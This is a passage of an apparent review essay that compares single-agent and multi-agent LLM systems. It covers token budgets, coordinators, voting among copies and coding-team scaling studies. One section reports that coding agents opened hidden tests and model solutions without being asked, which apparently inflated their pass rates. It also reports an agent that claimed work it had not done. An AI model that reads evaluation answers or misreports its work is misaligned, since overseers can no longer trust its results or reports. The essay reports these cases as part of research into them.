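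Newer models have overtaken all of those in the main experiment, but the threshold is still relevant because it applies to a model's score on a particular set of tasks. A stronger model will score above 45 per cent on the old tasks and should gain less from teammates there. People will also give it harder work, though, on which it may score below 45 per cent.

### Equal thinking budgets

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems …*, Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled token use more directly. They capped the tokens a single agent could use for reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer, and gave each team the same total to share. The models had no tools and answered questions that chain several facts together, such as which castle is in the city where the band behind a particular album formed.

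The five team designs were a chain of workers that each took one step, a group working on parallel subtasks, a group with roles such as solver and sceptic, a debate, and several independent attempts with a judge. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two question sets.

| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
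| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 38.6% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% | 38.7% |

Most teams did better than the single agent at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning. The single agent was ahead at budgets of 500 tokens and above. Its lead over the best team was three points at 1,000 tokens but only 0.3 at 10,000, so the word "outperform" in the paper's title describes the middle budgets better than the large ones.

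The single agent usually stopped well short of the token cap. With 10,000 tokens available, a single Qwen3 model used about 1,300 per question on one set and got 26.3 per cent right. Independent attempts with a judge used about 5,600 and also got 26.3 per cent right, while the group with roles used about 4,900 and got 27.1 per cent. In effect, working in teams made the model use more tokens but barely improved its accuracy.

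Asking a single agent to think for longer can give much of the improvement that a debate gives. On the harder questions, with thinking capped at 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.9 per cent alone and 47.0 per cent in a debate. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to list possible interpretations of the question before answering, it scored 45.5 per cent, a gain about two-thirds as large as the debate's. The budgets were only roughly equal, because Google treats the cap on Gemini's thinking as a guide rather than a strict limit.

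In *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*, Cui, Peng and colleagues found that a single agent consistently produced more varied ideas than a team on open-ended creative tasks when given the same prompts. This result counts against using a team to get more varied ideas on such tasks.

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect one agent to win. Let *C* be everything the single agent can see, *Y* the right answer, and *M* the messages that team members write on the basis of *C*. A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, says that

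*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more about the answer than the material it summarises. Anyone who holds the full material could write the same summary and draw the same conclusion from it, so the best possible decision based on *C* is at least as good as the best one based on *M*.

The inequality is correct, but it describes an agent that makes perfect use of everything it sees, and Tran and Kiela acknowledge that real models don't. The argument also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside *C*. When a worker searches the web or runs a test, it brings back new information, and the inequality no longer favours the single agent. Most of what coding agents do is work of this kind, so the inequality applies less to their work than to closed questions.

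Tran and Kiela tested what happens when a model makes poor use of its material by damaging the reasoning text before the model wrote its answer. The single agent still did better than the chain of workers when 30 per cent of the text was replaced with blanks or random words, but the chain did better at 70 per cent. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic never put the chain ahead. Wilson Lin at Cursor credits the success of large groups partly to each agent's small, uncluttered context. The test gives his explanation little support, because irrelevant sentences look more like the clutter in a long coding session than random words do. However, a day's work produces more clutter than the few sentences added in the test.

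### Small models under a coordinator

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether good organisation can make up for a weaker model. They gave a coordinator three workers, one to search the web, one to write and run code, and one to read files. The workers reported only to the coordinator. All the models were from the Qwen3 family. The study mainly compared a team of models with 8 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size) to a single model with 32 billion that used the tools itself. The scores below are percentages, obtained with explicit reasoning switched on for the coordinator and the single agents.

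| Benchmark | One 8B agent | 8B team | One 32B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (tasks with tools) | 21.8 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 40.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 45.5 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| MuSiQue (linked facts) | 13.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

In the full results of *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, the small team won once, tied once and lost three times against a 32B agent four times its size. That is a good result given the difference in size, but it is more modest than the claim in the abstract that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) published, which says small teams "consistently outperform" much larger single models.

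Extra compute can't explain the team's result, because the 8B team used 9,100 to 11,700 tokens per question, while a single 8B agent with reasoning switched on used 19,500. The team was also faster, averaging 8.5 seconds compared with 24.8 for the single 8B agent and 34.3 for the 32B one. The single agents reread their whole history at every step, whereas the coordinator worked from a short record of its plan and the results so far.

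The gain came from organisation and hardly from having more agents. The team's biggest advantages over the single 8B agent were in mathematics and science, but with reasoning switched on, the coordinator sent its helpers no work on the mathematics problems, and its calls on the science questions fell from 72 to five. Removing the short record cut the mathematics score from 55.0 to 36.7, while removing the worker that wrote code raised it to 60.0, a gain of only three problems out of 60. On GAIA, where the workers had plenty to do, the team got about two more questions right out of 165 than the single 8B agent. A single agent given the same short record might get most of the benefit.

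Żywot and colleagues also varied the size of the coordinator and the workers separately. With an 8-billion-parameter coordinator that reasoned, GAIA scores were 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 with workers of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. They conclude that the coordinator limits the team and that money spent on bigger workers is mostly wasted. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on web searches. In each of their three model families, a weak coordinator with strong workers beat a strong coordinator with weak workers by two to five questions in 100. Both sets of differences are small, and the tasks and models differ, so it remains unclear whether to use the more expensive model for the coordinator or the workers.

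### Voting among copies

Large groups look better when they may use more compute than the single agent. The classic example, *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024), puts the same question to many copies of a model and takes the most common answer. Accuracy generally rose with the number of copies, and 15 copies of Llama2-13B did about as well as one Llama2-70B, a model more than five times as large.

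All of that gain came from extra compute, because the copies had no roles and never communicated. The computation a model needs for each token is roughly proportional to its size, so 15 copies of the smaller model needed nearly three times as much as one copy of the larger. The method made sense for people who had no better model available. The copies only answered questions, without any of the tools that make a coding agent useful.

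*More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) later used the same voting method with up to 25 copies and found that it still helps with mathematics. The gains shrink quickly as agents are added, however. In *EMS* (2026), which saves money by ending the vote once a majority is certain, going from 9 to 13 agents on science questions used 29.9 per cent more tokens and improved accuracy by only 1.52 per cent.

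Voting can reduce success when agents have to act. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports a test in which a model proposed several next steps on a website and took the most popular one. On one benchmark, success fell from 22.6 per cent with a single proposal to 15.1 per cent with 20. On another, doubling the number of proposals from 10 to 20 made almost no difference. The drop on the first benchmark probably occurred because the same action can be worded in different ways, which splits its votes. Equivalent answers are easy to match in arithmetic but harder to match in programming, where two edits can do the same thing without sharing a line.

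*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* helps to separate the effect of compute from the effect of how agents are organised. On a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, using 20 times as much compute raised accuracy by up to 7.1 percentage points. At equal compute, debate beat a simple vote among copies by 1.3 points, and mixture-of-agents, in which later agents build on the answers of earlier ones, beat it by 2.7. Communication therefore improved accuracy, but by less than the extra compute did. This doesn't contradict Tran and Kiela, because they compared teams with one continuous line of reasoning rather than with a vote.

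### Anthropic's research system

In 2025 Anthropic described the system behind Claude's research feature, in which a lead agent breaks a question into parts and sends other agents to search for each part at the same time. According to ZenML's summary, a team with Claude Opus 4 as leader and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on Anthropic's internal research tests. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team split up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

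The team also used far more tokens. According to *Learnings from Building Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), another summary, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic acknowledged that such systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

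Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. This figure describes how closely scores and token use moved together, and harder questions may change both. The team's 90.2 per cent gain came from a different test, so the figure doesn't show how much of that gain came from tokens and how much from organisation. To find out, Anthropic would have to give a single Opus 4 nearly four times as many tokens and run it on the same questions as the team.

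The results of Kim and colleagues offer a rough check on Anthropic's. On their web-search benchmark, a variant of BrowseComp, a team with a coordinator did only 0.2 per cent better than one agent. Their computation budgets were small, and each of their questions has one hidden answer, whereas Anthropic's task of listing board members divides naturally into dozens of separate searches. Together, the two results suggest that Anthropic's gain depended mostly on extra computation and on questions that divide easily, and that the coordinator itself added little.

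The effects of token use and organisation are hard to separate completely. One agent can't always use four times as many tokens, because its context window fills up or it stops early, as the single agents did in Tran and Kiela's test. Dividing the work gives each agent a fresh window, so together they can use more tokens. For a search across hundreds of companies, that is a real benefit of organisation, even if it is measured only as higher token use.

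### Moonshot's agent swarm

Moonshot reported that its Kimi K2.5 model worked up to 4.5 times faster with up to 100 helpers. This result measures elapsed time, so unlike an accuracy score, it can't be divided into a part due to extra tokens and a part due to organisation. Extra agents running at once could produce the speed-up even if they used more tokens than one agent would. Organisation matters too, because the model has to find parts of the job that can run side by side.

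If the largest speed-up came from a run with all 100 helpers, and coordination took no time, Amdahl's law would imply that about 21 per cent of the work was serial. Twenty helpers would then make the job about four times as fast, and most of the remaining 80 would add to the cost but save little time.

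## Experiments that vary the size of a coding team

A direct test of whether a large team outperforms a small one would give the same job to teams of different sizes, keep the model and how the team is organised fixed, and measure quality, elapsed time and tokens used at each size. Hardly any experiments do all of this. Some measure only the resources the extra agents use, and others change the agents' roles as well as their number.

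In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) give the most detailed account of how agents communicate as a team grows. They ran teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents 1,902 times on small Python tasks. They logged every message, along with every file that an agent read or wrote with its file tools.

### Two tasks and three rules about files

In the first task, the team writes a function that processes customer orders. Destefanis and Aste split its specification into four parts: the function's inputs and outputs, the test for a valid order, the discounts, and how the results are sorted. No agent gets the whole specification or knows who holds the other parts, so the team has to piece it together. In the second task, transactions pass through a chain of four processing steps. Each agent owns one or more consecutive steps and knows only which step comes just before its own, so agents with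 adjacent steps have to agree on how to hand over data.

Teams had one, two, four or eight agents, and were either flat or had one agent whose prompt named it the coordinator. Some teams could write no file except the finished program, some could use files freely, and some had to share everything through files. Each configuration ran ten times, and a run passed only if the program passed every hidden test. Two longer chains, with 8 and 16 steps, gave bigger teams enough to do, and only the 16-step chain had teams of 16.

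### How messages grow with the team

The table shows flat teams on the order task, free to use files as they liked.

| Agents | Possible pairs | Messages per run | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6.1 | 10 of 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 28.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 8 | 28 | 71.3 | 10 of 10 |

Two agents already passed every time, so larger teams could only add overhead. The number of messages grew almost twelvefold as the team quadrupled, though the number per pair of agents fell from about six to two and a half. On the four-step chain, the number of messages was roughly proportional to *n*^1.92, where *n* is the number of agents, so doubling the team meant about 3.8 times as many messages, close to the growth in the number of pairs.

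Destefanis and Aste attribute most of this growth to a round of introductions early in the run, after which each agent stays in contact with only a few others. They infer this from the timing and number of messages, not their content. In one batch of runs on the order task, 90 per cent of the pairs that ever communicated had done so within the first fifth of the messaging period. In a second batch, teams of eight took about three-fifths of the period to reach 90 per cent.

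The explanation fits the chain better than the order task. In teams of eight, the average agent had repeated contact with 5.5 of its seven teammates on the order task and 3.0 on the chain. Agents that each hold a piece of the same specification have reasons to keep talking after their first contact.

Overstaffing also added messages. In a team of eight, four agents each hold one of the order specification's four parts, and the other four hold none. Across the eight-agent runs on this task, agents without a part sent 62 per cent of the messages, 13.7 each against 8.4 for the others, because they had to ask their teammates for everything. An agent with nothing to do therefore uses tokens and also takes up the attention of agents that have work.

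The 16-step chain avoids this problem because even in a team of 16 every agent has a step. Messages rose from 21.4 per run with four agents to 47.0 with eight, then barely changed with 16, at 46.8. The larger teams had mostly switched from writing to one teammate at a time to writing to the whole team. In 12 of the 20 runs where 16 agents could choose their files freely, every message was a broadcast to the whole team.

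| Messages per run | 8 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|
| To one named teammate | 34.6 | 12.2 |
| Broadcast to the whole team | 12.3 | 34.0 |
| All messages sent | 47.0 | 46.8 |
| Messages received, if each broadcast reaches every teammate | 121 | 522 |

Destefanis and Aste conclude that growth adds no messaging overhead in the largest teams. That holds for messages sent, but it may not hold for reading. A broadcast saves the sender from repeating itself, but in a team of 16 it has 15 recipients. The last row, calculated from their figures, shows that the number of messages received more than quadruples, and each one takes up room in the recipient's context.

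### Shared files instead of messages

A shared file has the same advantage as a broadcast, and agents can open it when they need it. On the order task, requiring files cut the tokens that agents wrote by about 25 per cent in teams of four and 42 per cent in teams of eight, compared with letting them choose. For teams of eight, the saving was 36 per cent in one batch and 49 per cent in the other. Agents also used fewer tokens rereading the earlier conversation, which accounts for most of the tokens in a run. In flat teams of eight, rereading took about 10.5 million tokens per run without the rule and 6.6 million with it.

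On the four-step chain, the same rule increased the tokens written by about 17 per cent with four agents and 10 per cent with eight. These agents were already passing their work along in files, so the rule only gave them more files to write and read. With 16 agents on the long chain, the rule raised token use from 333,000 to 578,000 per run, and every run passed with or without it.

If several agents keep requesting the same information, one of them should write it down where all can read it. Requiring a shared record mostly adds unnecessary work when each agent simply picks up the previous agent's output.

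Making files compulsory also slows the growth of communication as teams get larger. With a free choice on the order task, the total number of messages, file reads and file writes grew as *n* to a power between 1.70 and 2.11, depending on the batch. With compulsory files, the power fell to between 1.12 and 1.32. At 1.2, doubling the team multiplies communication by 2.3 instead of nearly four. This agrees with the theoretical argument that the best team size depends on how agents exchange information. However, the experiment didn't measure how long teams of each size took to finish, so it doesn't show which size is best.

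### Naming a coordinator

Naming one agent the coordinator in a sentence of the prompt did not make the others treat it as one. Destefanis and Aste looked for pairs of agents that carried an unusually large share of a run's messages, as a coordinator and its workers should. In teams of eight, they found none among 1,170 pairs on the order task and two among 1,077 on the chain task.

The coordinator did not reliably improve success either. It had the best chance of helping in a version of the order task where two agents held contradictory rules about whether an order for zero items is valid, because someone had to settle the question. Among teams of four with a free choice of files, those with a coordinator passed 8 of 10 runs and flat teams passed 12 of 20, a gap that chance could easily produce. In a later rerun with teams of eight, flat teams passed 69 of 91 runs and teams with a coordinator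 passed 69 of 93.

Passing the tests is an imperfect measure of good leadership here. The tests accepted only one of the two rules, and nobody told the agents which one, so a coordinator could settle the dispute promptly and still fail by choosing the wrong rule.

The experiment also doesn't test an enforced hierarchy. The named coordinator had no special tools, and all agents could still message each other directly. In theory, a coordinator helps by replacing those direct links. The result doesn't count against Walden Yan's argument for having one decision-maker either, because these coordinators couldn't enforce their decisions.

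A stronger instruction may not be enough. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompts for some groups made one agent the chief executive and required the rest to take assignments from it. Other groups had prompts with fixed roles or a general instruction to form teams. The choice of prompt made little difference. However, all the groups were building a computer game and all the games were bad, so any benefit from better organisation would have been hard to see.

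### The rounding rule that nobody owned

The eight-step chain produces invoices. Teams of two and teams of four each passed nine of ten runs, while teams of eight failed all ten. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only ten runs per team size.

Every failure involved the handoff between step 7, which calculates the tax, and step 8, which prepares the finished invoice. Under the specification, step 7 should pass on the tax unrounded, and step 8 should round every figure once at the end. Suppose, for example, that an invoice comes to 12.344 after a discount, and the tax is 10 per cent, or 1.2344. Adding the exact figures and rounding once gives 13.58. If step 7 rounds the tax to 1.23 first, the total comes to 13.57. The tests compare outputs exactly, so a one-cent difference fails the run.

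The experimenters assigned the steps in consecutive blocks. With two agents, one owned steps 5 to 8, and with four, one owned steps 7 and 8. In both cases that agent could read both halves of the rule and make them fit. With eight agents, steps 7 and 8 had different owners, and neither had the full rule.

More communication didn't solve the problem. The teams of eight discussed rounding in all ten runs and sent more messages than the teams of four. Destefanis and Aste say that each agent's step was correct by itself and that nobody was responsible for the boundary between steps. The error is still puzzling, because the invoice should have come out right if both agents had followed their instructions exactly. Something in the discussion or the joining of the steps must have made the rounding go wrong.

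The failure looks more like bad luck in how the work was divided than an effect of team size. On the 16-step chain, teams of 16 also had one step per agent, and all 20 runs with a free choice of files passed. A useful follow-up would divide the invoice chain among four agents, with steps 7 and 8 going to different agents. If those teams failed too, the number of agents would not be the cause. A manager with the same problem could give both steps to one agent, or make one agent responsible for the rounding rule and a test that checks a complete invoice.

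### Variation and peeking at the tests

Destefanis and Aste ran every flat configuration with more than one agent in two separate batches, with identical prompts and the same model. On the chain, the batches agreed closely. On the order task, 13 of the 27 configurations differed significantly between batches in their number of messages, and one averaged 31.4 messages per run in one batch and 2.0 in the other. Doubling the team multiplied the number of messages by about 3.4 in one batch and 5.4 in the other, so the rise from 6.1 to 71.3 is one sample of how such teams behave. The pass rate for any set of ten runs is also uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way.

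The tasks are short and artificial, and all the runs used one model and one coding tool. Real projects have larger files and vaguer requirements, and their specifications rarely divide neatly into four parts.

Agents also opened the hidden tests in 234 runs and read the model solution in 77, although no prompt asked them to look. The main findings held when Destefanis and Aste dropped the runs in which agents had read files outside their own workspace. They then moved the real files elsewhere, put harmless decoys in their place, and ran teams of eight on the order task another 244 times. In 80 per cent of these runs, an agent opened the decoy test file.

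The rerun confirmed that naming a coordinator made no difference and that compulsory files replace messages, which fell from 119 to 21 per run when the specification contained no contradiction. It also suggests that peeking at the real tests had helped some of the original teams. When the specification contained the contradictory rules and the teams couldn't share files, flat teams of eight passed all 20 of the original runs but only 20 of 30 in the rerun, where they couldn't reach the real tests. The rerun didn't include other team sizes or the chains, so the evidence for the growth in messages and the invoice failure comes only from the original runs.

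### Why eight is not the best team size

Wu and colleagues estimated what they call the "empirical optimal agent population" by having teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop, a library system and a birthday reminder. The agents had fixed roles, such as system architect and engineer, and the prompts stayed the same at every team size. They then divided each team's total tokens by its number of agents. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents for seven of the applications and at six for a cinema booking system.

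Tokens per agent can't support a recommendation to use eight agents, because a manager pays for the whole team and total tokens kept rising as the teams grew. An invented example shows how tokens per agent can fall while the total rises. Suppose the project takes 64,000 tokens of planning whatever the team size, each agent adds 5,000 tokens of its own, and coordination adds 1,000 tokens times the square of the number of agents.

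| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| 2 | 78,000 | 39,000 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| 8 | 168,000 | 21,000 |
| 16 | 400,000 | 25,000 |
| 32 | 1,248,000 | 39,000 |

Tokens per agent are lowest with eight agents, but eight agents use 2.4 times as many tokens in total as one agent to build the same application. The average falls at first because planning takes a fixed number of tokens, which a larger team divides among more agents. It would fall even if the added agents were useless, since an agent that read its instructions and then stopped would use fewer tokens than its teammates.

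Wu and colleagues don't report quality or elapsed time by team size, so eight agents could still be a better choice than four if they built better applications or finished much sooner. The rise in total tokens fits the theoretical prediction that each added agent brings its own overhead. The later rise in tokens per agent suggests that this overhead grows faster than the team, as expected if agents spend a growing share of their effort coordinating with each other.

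### The Surgical Team Model against two rivals

In the second half of their study, Wu and colleagues tested their Surgical Team Model, which staffs Brooks's surgical team with agents. Specialists in areas such as design, coding and testing work under a coordinator and communicate directly only where their tasks depend on each other.

The first comparison was with MetaGPT, a system that gives agents the job roles found in a software company. The second was with Claude Code, which served as the single-agent baseline. The systems built five web applications, and Wu and colleagues measured how much of the required functionality worked. The table gives the averages from both comparisons.

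| Comparison | System | Functions completed | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Surgical Team Model | 84% | 7,637 | 136.0 |
| First | MetaGPT | 51% | 1,896 | 23.5 |
| Second | Surgical Team Model | 85.7% | 7,437 | 214.5 |
| Second | Claude Code | 82.0% | 7,280 | 159.7 |

The Surgical Team Model beat MetaGPT by a large margin, but it used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long. Some of the gain may have come from doing more work, and running MetaGPT with the same budget would show how much.

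The comparison with Claude Code involves similar token counts, but the average lead across the five applications is only 3.7 points. That is weak evidence of an advantage, because the Surgical Team Model's own scores on some of the same applications changed by much more between the two comparisons. Its score rose from 78 to 100 per cent on the equipment-borrowing system and fell from 88 to 74.3 per cent on one of the two inventory applications.

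One row of the second comparison also contains an implausible token count. For the other inventory application, Wu and colleagues list 1,174 tokens for both systems, although Claude Code produced 1,070 lines of working code and the Surgical Team Model 861. A line of code usually takes several tokens, and the other four applications took between 6,396 and 12,802 tokens. The entry is probably missing a digit. Without this row, the difference in tokens stays at about 2 per cent, but the Surgical Team Model is about 6 per cent slower than Claude Code instead of 34 per cent. It took 463 seconds on that application, and Claude Code took 225.

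None of this is evidence for or against the supposed optimum of eight agents, because the two halves of the study used different models and the second half did not vary the size of the team.

### When extra agents improve the program

To measure what additional agents contribute, an experiment needs tasks that one agent can't finish alone. ProgramBench has 200 such tasks. In each, the agents receive a working program that they can run but not read, along with its documentation, and must rebuild it. Hidden tests then compare the copy's behaviour with the original's.

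*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of 2, 4, 8 and 16 workers under one coordinator on all 200 tasks. The coordinator ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three OpenAI models in the study, and the workers ran on Luna, the cheapest. Workers reported only to the coordinator, so the hierarchy was enforced. The study also varied what the workers did, and this mattered more than the number of workers.

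Every increase in team size raised the score when the workers explored the original program and planned the copy while the coordinator wrote the code. Teams with two workers scored 3.2 per cent higher than a single Sol agent, and teams with 16 scored 7.1 per cent higher. When the workers wrote or tested the code instead, scores rose between two and four workers, then levelled off up to 16.

Samway and colleagues found that more coders spread the program over more files, which the coordinator then had to fit together. The coders rarely wrote to the same file, so colliding edits don't explain why adding more of them stopped helping. More testers gave the coordinator little new information. Planners kept finding out new things about the original program, and sixteen of them could each explore a different part at once. On a second benchmark, which supplies the program's layout in advance, planning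 helped less and workers helped most by writing code.

Using more workers could partly make up for using cheaper models. The coordinator with 16 cheap planners came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team that averaged about five workers, and cost 70 per cent less. But a weaker coordinator cancelled that advantage. When Terra, the middle model, coordinated Luna workers, the team scored 10.3 per cent below a single Sol agent. This favours spending on the coordinator, as Żywot and colleagues recommended. Each fixed team size had only one run per task, so small differences between neighbouring sizes may be noise.

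Samway and colleagues also let workers send messages while they worked. This did not improve the scores of Sol and Terra teams, and it lowered those of Luna teams by between 4.4 and 7.1 points. In Sol teams with detailed instructions, about 84 per cent of messages went to the coordinator, which would have received the workers' reports anyway.

Two smaller studies reach opposite conclusions about going from a handful of agents to seven or eight. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) also supports the pessimistic view, with an example in which a coordinator divides work less carefully among eight workers than among four.

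*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) raised the maximum number of agents from two to eight on a set of Python libraries. Scores rose at each step, and each extra percentage point consistently cost five to six dollars. The agents worked on one shared copy of the code, and the system caught conflicting edits as they happened rather than at a final merge. That probably explains some of the steady gains. The experiment did not test a maximum above eight.

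Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents on command-line jobs. With GPT-5 mini, success rose from 29.6 per cent with one agent to 34.1 per cent with three and 34.8 per cent with five, then fell to 31.5 per cent with seven. With the weaker GPT-5 nano, success stayed at about 10 per cent for all team sizes. But these agents mostly worked one after another, so larger teams had longer queues. Jobs that ran out of time rose from about three per run with a single GPT-5 mini agent to 50 with seven. Each larger team also had new roles and more opportunities to send work back. The drop at seven therefore suggests that long chains of approval are risky under a deadline, but it is weak evidence about agents working in parallel.

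### From 32 agents to 1,024

Few experiments compare coding teams of different sizes beyond 16 workers. The main ones from 2026 come from Anthropic, Microsoft, and Wu and colleagues, who tested up to 32 workers but did not report quality by team size.

Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. As the groups grew, the share of proposed changes that were merged into the shared program fell, steeply for the older models. Groups of 80 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. This would be expected if merging is a queue that gets longer with every agent.

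Newer models merged most of the changes they proposed, so the limit is not fixed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so by working almost entirely in their own files, while Sonnet 5 agents did so even though they worked on each other's files. A high merge rate does not guarantee a good product, however. The games ran at the wrong speed for people, and players could not understand the controls.

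Starting many copies of a model at once causes its own problems. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their first code branch the same name, which supports the theoretical concern that identical agents will all choose the same task.

The Microsoft researchers allowed for this by starting their agents one at a time, 30 seconds apart for the first hour and three seconds apart after that. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave flat teams six hours to rebuild the five hardest programs in ProgramBench. All the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and had the same prompt apart from their names. The table adds the approximate number of agent-hours available to each team, calculated from the starting times.

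| Agents | Hidden tests passed, average | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 6 |
| 8 | 20.7% | 48 |
| 32 | 26.5% | 188 |
| 128 | 28.8% | 700 |

Zhan and colleagues tested larger teams on one of the programs, the document converter pandoc. A single agent passed 33.9 per cent of the tests, 128 agents passed 50.9 per cent and 1,024 agents passed 55.1 per cent. Larger teams were also faster. The team of 128 had passed 30 per cent of the tests by the half-hour check, when only about 60 of its agents had started. Thirty-two agents reached 30 per cent by the one-hour check and eight by the 90-minute check, while the single agent still had not reached it after two hours.

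This is the best experimental evidence for using large numbers of agents. Quality kept improving at team sizes where a simple version of Brooks's law would predict collapse. But going from one agent to 128 took more than 100 times as many agent-hours and improved quality by 9.5 percentage points. On pandoc, going from 128 to 1,024 agents multiplied the agent-hours by about seven again and added another 4.1 points. Someone with a deadline and a large budget might find these gains worthwhile, but few others would.

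These agents coordinated their work. Each one announced on a shared board which part of the program it was taking, and worked on its own copy of the code. It compared its results with the original program before merging them, then posted a short summary. Agents also recorded failed approaches so that others wouldn't repeat them. In the pandoc run with 1,024 agents, some began merging other agents' work without being assigned to. Zhan and colleagues argue that a central coordinator would have become a bottleneck at this scale, but they did not run a team with one for comparison.

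Their results seem to conflict with those of Samway and colleagues, who found that adding coders beyond four didn't help. The difficulty of the programs probably doesn't explain the difference, because Samway's teams gained most on the easier ones. How the teams were organised may explain more. In Samway's teams, one coordinator had to fit everything together, while Zhan's agents each merged their own work. Zhan's agents also used the stronger model throughout and had to keep working for the full six hours. Nobody has yet changed these conditions one at a time.

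The Microsoft experiment gave every team the same amount of time and let compute grow with team size, so it can't show whether 128 agents are a good use of 700 agent-hours. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, found that a single agent did at least as well as a team for the same money on randomly chosen tasks of this kind, though they did not vary the size of the team. But one agent can't fit 700 hours of work into six, so a manager who needs the result that soon can't use a single agent instead. A fairer comparison would be with eight or 32 agents given a stronger model or more time.

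## Experiments on dividing and merging the work

Two programmers can each write a correct feature and still break the program when they combine their changes. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how often this happens to AI agents. Its 652 tasks are built from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. Each task asks for two compatible features that usually need changes to the same code. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines each.

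### Two agents, two features

Each agent gets one feature and never sees the other feature's description. The two agents work at the same time on separate copies of the code. They can message each other, but neither can see the other's copy. At the end, software merges the two sets of changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts, and runs the tests for both features. A pair passes only if both sets of tests pass. For comparison, a single agent does both features.

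| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6% | 5% |

With the two strongest models, pairs passed about 44 per cent fewer tasks than single agents. People quote several figures for this loss because the paper gives it as 30 per cent, 41 per cent and roughly half in different places. A shortage of steps doesn't explain the loss, because each agent could take up to 100 steps, so a pair had twice as many as a single agent, and raising the limit didn't help.

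Messages made almost no difference to the pass rate. GPT-5 pairs passed 27.9 per cent of the tasks whether or not they could send messages. The average across all five models was 17.1 per cent with messages and 17.6 per cent without. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating, which reduced merge conflicts for most models. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 52 per cent for the others.

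But two agents can agree on who edits which lines and still write code that doesn't fit together. In one task, two agents extended the same function for grouping items. One was adding an option to control whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same group, and the option had to default to False. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. To avoid a conflict, the second agent also added its partner's option to its own copy, but it reported the default as True, and neither agent noticed the error. As with the invoice-rounding failure, the problem was a detail that had to match across two agents' parts.

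### How the pairs failed

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42 per cent of them, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32 per cent, an agent failed to do what it had promised. In the remaining 26 per cent, communication itself broke down.

In one run, an agent warned its partner that adding a certain piece of code to both branches "WILL create a merge conflict". The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that piece, and its faulty version survived the merge. In another run, an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer. A third agent promised to add two settings to a function and reported doing so, but the merged code contained only one. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that the agents' fluent English often hid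 the failures, although Hao Zhu, one of the lead researchers, had expected fluent agents to coordinate more closely.

Some of the worst failures produced no merge conflict. In one case, an agent added functions for registering filters while its partner rewrote the class around them. Git merged the two versions cleanly, but the new functions were lost. Neither agent could have caught this, because neither saw the merged program. Such failures are easier to catch in most real projects, where programmers can fetch each other's branches and test the combined result before they release it.

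Khatua and colleagues later reported, however, that pairs of human developers solve nine out of ten tasks under the same restrictions, while agents solve three. Even when each agent was able to write its own feature alone, pairs using the best models failed about half the time. So two workers can split these tasks, and the agents' main weakness here isn't programming.

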